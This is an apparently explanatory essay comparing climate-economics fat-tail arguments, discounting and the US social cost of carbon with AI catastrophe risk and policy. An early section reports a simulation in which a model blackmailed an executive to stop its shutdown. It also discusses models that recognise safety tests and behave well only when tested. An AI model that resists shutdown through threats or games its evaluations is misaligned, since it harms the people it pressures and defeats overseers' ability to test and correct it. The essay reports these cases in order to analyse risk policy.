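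This extra ignorance supports Weitzman's case for worrying about the tail but undermines his case for a particular policy, because regulators have no AI equivalent of his curve relating greenhouse gases to the chance of extreme warming.

### Systems that respond to safeguards

People who misuse AI look for gaps in its safeguards, as terrorists do with airport security, and a capable AI system might do so too. A warmer climate can release more carbon, but climate change involves no adversary looking for ways around defenses such as sea walls.

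Leigh describes a simulation in which Anthropic had a model act as a company's email agent. The model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most other leading models, given the same scenario, also chose blackmail most of the time. The scenario was artificial, so it is poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it shows that a model can act against an attempt to control it without anyone telling it to.

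Such behaviour would make safety tests less informative. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, a safe system always passes a test, and a dangerous one fails nine times in ten. After one pass, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 2 percent. Now suppose nine in ten dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well whenever they are tested. One pass then lowers the chance only to about 18.5 percent, and further passes would never bring it below 18 percent.

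In Weitzman's model, a few dozen independent observations can be enough to make the tail unimportant. But if an AI system can recognise when it is being tested, its results may not be independent, and a thousand passes could provide little more evidence than one. The tail would then stay fat for longer than the amount of testing suggests.

### How slowly extreme warming arrives

The fat tail of climate sensitivity describes warming after the planet has fully adjusted, an adjustment that could take millennia. Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, argued that economists had given this delay too little attention.

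The deep ocean absorbs heat, so the surface cannot reach its final temperature until the ocean has warmed too. If climate sensitivity is high, strong feedbacks make it harder for the planet to shed extra energy, so its temperature takes longer to settle. In a simple model, the response time grows with the square of climate sensitivity. If about 63 percent of the warming takes 50 years at a sensitivity of 1.5°C, the same share takes 5,000 years at 15°C.

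Warming at any given date has an upper limit because the planet can have absorbed only so much energy by then. A distribution with an upper limit cannot have a fat tail, so the temperature in 2200 cannot have one, even though climate sensitivity can.

Roe and Bauman tested how much this matters using a steep damage function from Weitzman, in which 6°C of warming halves consumption. They set η at 3, growth at 2 percent a year and impatience at zero. After a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, warming would take about 250 years to reach 6°C even with feedbacks three standard deviations above average. People would then be 66 times richer than today instead of 141 times, and society would give up less than 1 percent of its consumption to avoid that loss.

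If emissions keep growing through the century, median warming reaches 4°C by 2100. Willingness to pay then rises to about 40 percent with the steep damage function, but is 0.3 percent with Nordhaus's milder one. The 40 percent figure comes from high emissions and severe damage, not from the remote tail of climate sensitivity. So the delay weakens Weitzman's main example of a fat tail, but it is no reason to think that unchecked emissions are safe.

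The length of the delay is uncertain. In *Tall tales and fat tails*, Calel, Stainforth and Dietz (2015) agreed that temperatures along the way matter more than the eventual level, but they also found that uncertainty about the climate's effective heat capacity strongly affects the economics. If the ocean takes up less heat than expected, high temperatures arrive sooner.

The deep ocean slows global warming, but AI has no equivalent delay, since people can copy software in minutes. The Resources essay concludes that because the danger is near, efforts to reduce it must begin immediately. However, that nearness is a forecast that no physical law guarantees. Its author also admits not knowing how likely the catastrophes are, and a near danger would not justify much spending if its probability were negligible.

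### What discounting does to a near loss and a distant one

The table gives the value today of a $1 trillion loss. *The Shadow Price of Capital* reports that US government guidance recommended discount rates of 3 and 7 percent in 2003. The table's middle rate, 4 percent, lies between them.

| Years until the loss | At 1% | At 4% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 billion | $676 billion | $508 billion |
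| 50 | $608 billion | $141 billion | $34 billion |
| 200 | $137 billion | $392 million | $1.3 million |

At a 4 percent discount rate, a loss 10 years away counts for about 1,700 times as much as the same loss 200 years away. The choice of rate matters much less for the nearer loss. Raising the rate from 1 to 7 percent cuts the present value of the 10-year loss by less than half but divides that of the 200-year loss by about 100,000.

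Uncertainty about the discount rate raises the present value of the distant loss. If 1 and 7 percent are equally likely, the average present value of the 200-year loss is $68 billion, about 174 times its value at 4 percent. In another 2009 article, Weitzman showed that even a tiny chance of near-zero impatience can make far-off climate damage matter a great deal.

These figures suit monetary losses to people much richer than we are. They are misleading for ruin or extinction, because much of the usual discount rate reflects the expectation that people will keep getting richer. In Roe and Bauman's calculation, that expectation accounts for the entire 6 percent rate. A catastrophe that left people poorer than today would remove this reason for discounting.

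Growth is not a good reason to discount extinction either, because richer people would pay more to stay alive. Suppose η is 2, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and a life today is worth 180 years of consumption. In the value-of-life model, a life 200 years from now would be worth about 2,800 times as much money as a life today. That slightly more than cancels 200 years of discounting at 4 percent, the part of the discount rate due to growth. The only remaining reason to discount is impatience, which at 1 percent a year makes extinction in 10 years count about 6.6 times as much as extinction in 200 years.

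This helps explain why Weitzman could claim that fat-tailed uncertainty can "readily outweigh the effects of discounting". Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail, but that impatience could still matter under plausible assumptions. AI's shorter timescale therefore makes a large difference when we compare ordinary economic damage, but a much smaller one for extinctions.

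### Who objects to the discounting

Leigh concludes that extinction is a different kind of disaster because it ends all later well-being. The discount rate matters even if extinction could happen tomorrow, because it determines how much that later well-being is worth. Constant well-being that lasts forever is worth about 100 years of well-being at a discount rate of 1 percent, and about 25 years at 4 percent. Leigh thinks that rates suited to income give absurd results when applied to lives, since at 5 percent a year Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all eight billion people alive today.

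The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, makes a different complaint in *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*. It criticises Acemoglu and Lensman for using the Ramsey growth framework, the source of the standard discounting formula, which economists also use to estimate the social cost of carbon. It says the framework is on "shaky scientific ground" and fears that AI economics will serve a political agenda, as it believes climate economics has.

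Rejecting the framework would not necessarily weaken regulation. *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, rejects the two most popular approaches to discounting and proposes a social discount rate of zero. At that rate, climate damage two centuries away would count as much as the same damage today. In *Discounting the Distant Future*, Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023) criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency for inferring its rate from market returns without engaging with the ethical debate.

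If an AI disaster happens within ten years, the choice between these positions changes the value of a given loss by at most a factor of two. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's objection is stronger against the model it criticized, because Acemoglu and Lensman compare benefits and damage over many decades.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) criticised longtermist proposals for AI policy, arguing that policymakers inevitably have to discount future consequences. This objection is reasonable when the case for a policy rests on people who might live thousands of years from now, but it has little force when the case rests on people who would be alive when the catastrophe happened.

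### A few developers and a shared danger

Almost everyone causes some carbon emissions, but one household cannot noticeably change the climate. Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, so a decision by one of them might noticeably affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nvidia is the leading supplier of the advanced chips these companies use.

Extinction would also kill the people who run these companies, but this gives them far too little reason for caution because, as with carbon, most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose that releasing a system adds a 1 percent risk of extinction. An executive who values their own life at $100 million and cares only about themselves would treat that risk as a $1 million cost, and would release the system if they expected to earn more than that from it. At $10 million a life, the same risk costs the American population $34 trillion. Acemoglu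 and Lensman likewise find that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage.

Competition makes restraint harder. The Resources essay argues that without federal rules, no AI company has an incentive to slow down. A country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces warming a little, unless production moves abroad, whereas an AI developer that stops alone may achieve nothing if a rival builds the same system a few months later. Stopping may even increase the risk if the rival is less careful. A small number of developers could more easily reach an agreement and monitor each other, but each would also have more to gain by breaking the agreement.

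Concentrated control of AI can itself be dangerous. Leigh warns that a government or company with AI far beyond human ability might gain so large an advantage that competition, diplomacy and elections no longer restrain it. Being the largest carbon emitter does not give anyone that kind of power. But AI may not stay concentrated. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the number of people a regulator has to worry about grows quickly.

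### A technology that might also protect people

Besides its economic and medical benefits, AI might reduce the risk of other catastrophes. Leigh cites a 2026 model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which technology creates danger directly but also provides more resources and tools for protection. Astronomy, for example, has made asteroids less threatening. AI could help design vaccines against new diseases, although the same tools could also help someone create such diseases.

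The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Leigh reports, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, with AI contributing around 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics around 3. All the dangers other than AI total about 7 percent, so an AI that eliminated them but carried a 10 percent risk of its own would still reduce humanity's chance of survival. If its own risk were 2 percent, it would break even by removing slightly more than a quarter of the other risks. Ord's figures are personal judgments, and they may already allow for some help from AI.

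It is harder to know how much AI could reduce the risks from AI itself. AI systems might find flaws in one another faster than human researchers can, but the researchers would have to trust the systems' reports. If a dangerous system can recognise a safety test, it might also recognise when people are relying on it to check another system. Weaker systems that researchers understand better could be safer to use as checkers, though they might miss what a stronger system is hiding.

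Restrictions on AI could sacrifice this protection, depending on what they cover. Leigh sees the economic problem as the mix of innovation, rather than innovation itself. A government could restrict the most capable general-purpose systems while funding narrower tools that detect diseases or test software. A carbon tax does not have to distinguish between harmful and protective emissions, because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming.

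## What fat-tail arguments changed in climate policy, and what AI advocates can learn

Officials can cite an argument without acting on it, or act on a danger for reasons unrelated to the argument. The social cost of carbon is the clearest test of Weitzman's influence, because American officials published how they calculated it, which papers they considered and which questions they left open.

### The tail in the American carbon price

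According to Global ELR's *Social Cost of Carbon*, US agencies began estimating the cost of carbon emissions after a 2008 court decision. At first, each agency chose its own figure. The first government-wide estimates appeared in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010).

The group ran three climate-economy models with a distribution of climate sensitivity that the scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker proposed in 2007. Roe and Baker assumed that the strength of the climate's feedbacks follows a bell curve. The standard formula for climate sensitivity turns that bell curve into a power law in temperature, with an exponent of 1. The group cut this distribution off at 10°C. Fitting the distribution to the group's published percentiles suggests the cut removed about 8 percent of the probability.

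This fat tail came from climate science rather than from Weitzman. The group preferred it to three alternatives because it had a basis in physical theory and because its 95th percentile, 7.1°C, was close to the average from 21 earlier studies. The alternatives had 95th percentiles of 5.2 to 6.0°C.

The group published four values for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010. Three were averages of $5, $21 and $35, at discount rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 percent. The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile at 3 percent, so only one model run in twenty gave a higher figure. The group included it largely because people might pay extra to avoid rare, very large losses, and the averages did not reflect that. But a percentile accounts for the tail only crudely. The figure would still have been $65 if the worst 1 percent of outcomes had been ten times as costly.

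The tail raised the central value. At the 3 percent discount rate, the median run gave $14 and the average was $21. But the calculation was risk-neutral, so it left out the rise in marginal utility that drives the dismal theorem. The group cited Weitzman, Nordhaus's reply and a study in which Pindyck mostly found a modest effect, then left the disagreement to further research.

Agencies used the $65 figure mainly to test how sensitive their results were. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton 2011), by three economists who had worked on the estimates, gives the example of emissions and fuel-economy standards for new cars. With drivers' fuel savings excluded, the costs of the standards exceeded their benefits by $68 billion before carbon was counted. Valuing the carbon reductions at the central figure added $177 billion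 in benefits, for a net gain of $108 billion.

By the agencies' figures, the standards would break even at about $8 a tonne. They would fail this test at the $5 value, so the choice of discount rate could change the result. Using the $65 tail value would only increase the net gain, to about $470 billion. Even the central value may not have been decisive, because the agencies also estimated more than $1.5 trillion in fuel savings.

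Global ELR cites a government count of more than 150 regulatory actions that have used the social cost of carbon since 2008. The count does not measure how often the figure changed a rule.

Weitzman returned to the subject in a short 2014 paper, "Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon". He showed that the number could be much higher if the tail of damage is fat enough and η is above 1, because cutting emissions would then act as insurance against catastrophe. The federal averages could not reflect this while they remained risk-neutral. Agencies continued to publish the percentile separately. For emissions in 2015, EPA's *Climate Change* page listed an average of $39 and a 95th percentile of $116, both from a 2013 update. (EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

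### From $51 to $190 to nothing

The official number then changed with each administration. The first Trump administration used values of $1 to $7, and the Biden administration restored the earlier estimate, adjusted for inflation to $51, according to Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). In late 2023 EPA raised its own central value to $190 for emissions in 2020.

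EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes the changes behind the increase. EPA used new projections of population, income and emissions, a newer climate model and three new damage functions. It lowered the near-term discount rates to between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. It also built risk aversion into the estimates, so that a loss counts for more when it falls on people who are already poorer. This is the closest that official US practice came to Weitzman's argument.

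The discount rate had a larger visible effect. According to the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, EPA's value for 2020 was $120 at a 2.5 percent discount rate and $340 at 1.5 percent. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Is About to Get Much* attributed the rise from $51 largely to the lower rate and better science. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) complained that EPA never showed how much each change had contributed to the increase, even though EPA now projected less than a third of the emissions in the earlier estimates.

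In *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated $185 a tonne, similar to EPA's figure. The two estimates are only partly independent, because EPA took its projections and one of its damage functions from the same research programme.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group, withdrew its estimates and told EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon. In his order, he objected to politicisation, poor science and the lack of a basis in legislation. The Institute for Policy Integrity noted that EPA's 2 percent rate had matched the White House budget office's November 2023 guidance, but a second order that January revoked this guidance. In May the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it.

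### Temperature targets and British carbon values

The 2°C target is older than Weitzman's theorem, although temperature targets look like a response to fat tails because they set a limit instead of balancing costs and benefits. Nordhaus observed in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. A German advisory council used similar reasoning in 1995, and European Union ministers adopted 2°C the following year. The 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement of 2015 owed much to small island states, which feared rising seas.

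Like Weitzman's, these arguments treat conditions outside past experience as dangerous, but none of them depends on a fat tail, a utility function or a value for the end of civilisation.

Britain's carbon values are a closer case. In July 2009 the government stopped basing them on estimates of climate damage and began using the cost of meeting its emissions targets. Officials gave the wide uncertainty about damage as one reason, which resembles Weitzman's objection to precise estimates. The more immediate reason was probably the Climate Change Act of 2008, which had made a long-term target legally binding. A value based on damage could have led officials to reject measures needed to meet that target.

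This method avoids putting a price on catastrophe, but somebody still has to choose the target. After Parliament tightened Britain's target to net zero in 2019, the government raised its central carbon value for 2020 to £241 a tonne without needing a new estimate of climate damage.

### How research thinned the tail

In 2009 Weitzman put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C at about 5 percent. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and co-authors combined evidence from the physics of feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates. They put the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity at 4.7°C, or 5.7°C under more cautious assumptions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with less confidence in the upper end than in the lower.

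The first row of the table gives Weitzman's own power-law curve. The other two curves extend the 2021 range, on the assumption that it leaves a 5 percent chance above 5°C. All three have a median of 3°C.

| Curve | Above 5°C | Above 7°C | Above 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman's power law | 11% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 2021 range, power law | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 2021 range, lognormal | 5% | 0.3% | 0.005% |

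The new evidence makes 10°C much less likely on either curve. But the two curves that fit the 2021 range still differ by a factor of about 40 at 10°C, so Weitzman was right that data from the middle of a distribution cannot determine its far tail.

Some scientists dispute the narrower range. In 2023, James Hansen and colleagues used ice-age temperatures to argue for a climate sensitivity of 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C. In 2024, Vince Cooper and colleagues argued that ice sheets had made the ice-age climate unusually sensitive. From their combined evidence, they estimated a range of 2.1 to 4.1°C. If Hansen's estimate is right, severe warming is much more likely, but even its upper end is below the 7°C that Weitzman gave a 5 percent chance.

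An argument that rests on ignorance weakens as research reduces that ignorance, as the dismal theorem predicts when consumption has a fixed floor. The case for cutting emissions survived because it also rested on likely damage. EPA's social cost of carbon nearly quadrupled after the range of estimated warming had narrowed.

AI advocates could face the same problem. If their main argument is that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, better safety tests may weaken it. They would do better to say in advance which test results would raise or lower their concern. Research on AI could also fatten the estimated tail, for example by showing that safeguards fail together.

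### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger lies

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in 2012 that tested how uncertainty affects cooperation. Students played in groups of ten, and each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Players could keep their chips or contribute them, and every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, each player lost €15. Before deciding, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

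When players know the threshold, each has a good reason to contribute if the others do. Suppose everyone plans to give 15 chips. A player who withholds one €1 chip saves less than €1 and loses €15, because the group then falls just short of the threshold.

The incentive changes if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. A player who withholds one chip keeps €1 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. The player also loses the chip's 5-cent payment, but still comes out 80 cents ahead. Across the whole group, these losses add up to €2.

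The results followed these incentives. Groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Players pledged less than their proposed targets required, then contributed less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in one version could range from €10 to €20, made little difference.

Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2014 that groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was small, but that narrowing the range moderately was not enough. With the payoffs above, a player gains from contributing the last chip only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide.

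Weitzman's theorem is about the size of a loss, whereas cooperation in these games failed because players did not know what would trigger the loss. But a twofold range of losses is far from a fat tail, so the experiment does not test how people respond to the uncertainty Weitzman described.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control. The experiments suggest that a vague warning about such a threshold may win promises from developers without changing what they do. Evidence that places the danger within a narrow range of capabilities would help more. An agreement with penalties would too, because it would not depend on each developer's fear of being the one to cause the catastrophe.

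### Would a single number help?

Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, suggested that forecasts of AI capabilities and risks could improve policy, as estimates of the social cost of carbon had. She did not propose a dollar figure, and warned that AI may develop faster than climate change and is harder to quantify, and that experts will probably disagree about it more.

The American record gives some support to the idea. Before 2008, federal cost-benefit analyses assigned no value to carbon emissions. A common number let agencies count them in rules about cars, buildings and vending machines. Greenstone and colleagues reported that states also used it in decisions, including at a Colorado hearing on closing coal plants. In April 2024, EPA presented its new values to Vermont's climate council (EPA 2024). States can keep using such a number after the federal government withdraws it.

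But the number mattered because agencies already had to compare costs and benefits, and because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. The obvious equivalent would be a charge for each release of a new system. At $10 million a life, a 1 in a million chance of killing every American is an expected loss of $3.4 billion. If some experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead, the charge could be as high as $340 billion.

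A single number is also easy to attack. One administration could cut the social cost of carbon from about $50 to a few dollars by changing the assumptions, and another could abolish it by order. A published range, with the assumptions behind each figure, would be harder to use but show more accurately how little anyone knows. The 2010 group published such a range, but agencies still relied mainly on the central value.

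### Do worst cases persuade people?

A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, argues that years of frightening messages produced denial and helplessness. It adds many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not already lost. *To Address AI Risks* likewise warns that messages of doom push people away. Both are commentary based on experience and offer no data on how audiences responded.

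A study published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of presenting climate change on nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to arouse negative emotions did the most to make people willing to share climate information, raising it by about 12 percent, but other approaches did more to change beliefs and win support for policies. None of the 11 persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting.

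Fear may therefore be better at getting attention than prompting action, and it can direct that attention to something the audience cares less about. The campaigner's essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job losses and 27 percent about AI systems that escape control, the lowest share for any concern. Extinction still matters, but a campaign that mentions only extinction leaves out the job losses that most people worry about.

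The essay also expresses doubt that a crisis is enough. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not bring action in proportion to the problem, and it predicts that attention to the Hugging Face attack will fade in the same way. The AI case is already somewhat different, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the breaches of 2026. But those pauses were voluntary, and the companies can end them whenever they choose.

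### Do governments adopt what economists recommend?

Most climate economists recommend a price on carbon, but the US Congress failed to pass a national trading system. Greenstone and colleagues presented the social cost of carbon as a way to choose among the many smaller rules that would take its place. *Resources* describes carbon pricing as one of many beneficial policies the federal government has never adopted. *To Address AI Risks* concludes that most progress came from "an ugly mishmash" of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and other measures.

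The rest of the world has gone further. In 2025 the World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and emissions trading systems, covering about 28 percent of global emissions. Governments do sometimes adopt the carbon pricing that economists recommend, but often with exemptions or at prices well below the estimated damage from emissions.

Subsidies have been easier to pass but are not necessarily more durable. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered American clean energy hundreds of billions of dollars. *To Address AI Risks* gives credit for the law to organisations that had spent years drafting policies and building relationships with politicians. Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025, after the party in power changed.

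AI advocates can copy the preparation more easily than the policies. They can draft rules, train specialists and test safeguards before a crisis gives legislators a reason to act. But climate policy also became easier as solar panels and batteries grew so cheap that people bought them even if they didn't care about the climate. *To Address AI Risks* doubts that safe AI will ever have such an advantage over unsafe AI. If that is right, developers will have less reason to choose safety on their own, and governments will have to rely more on mandates.
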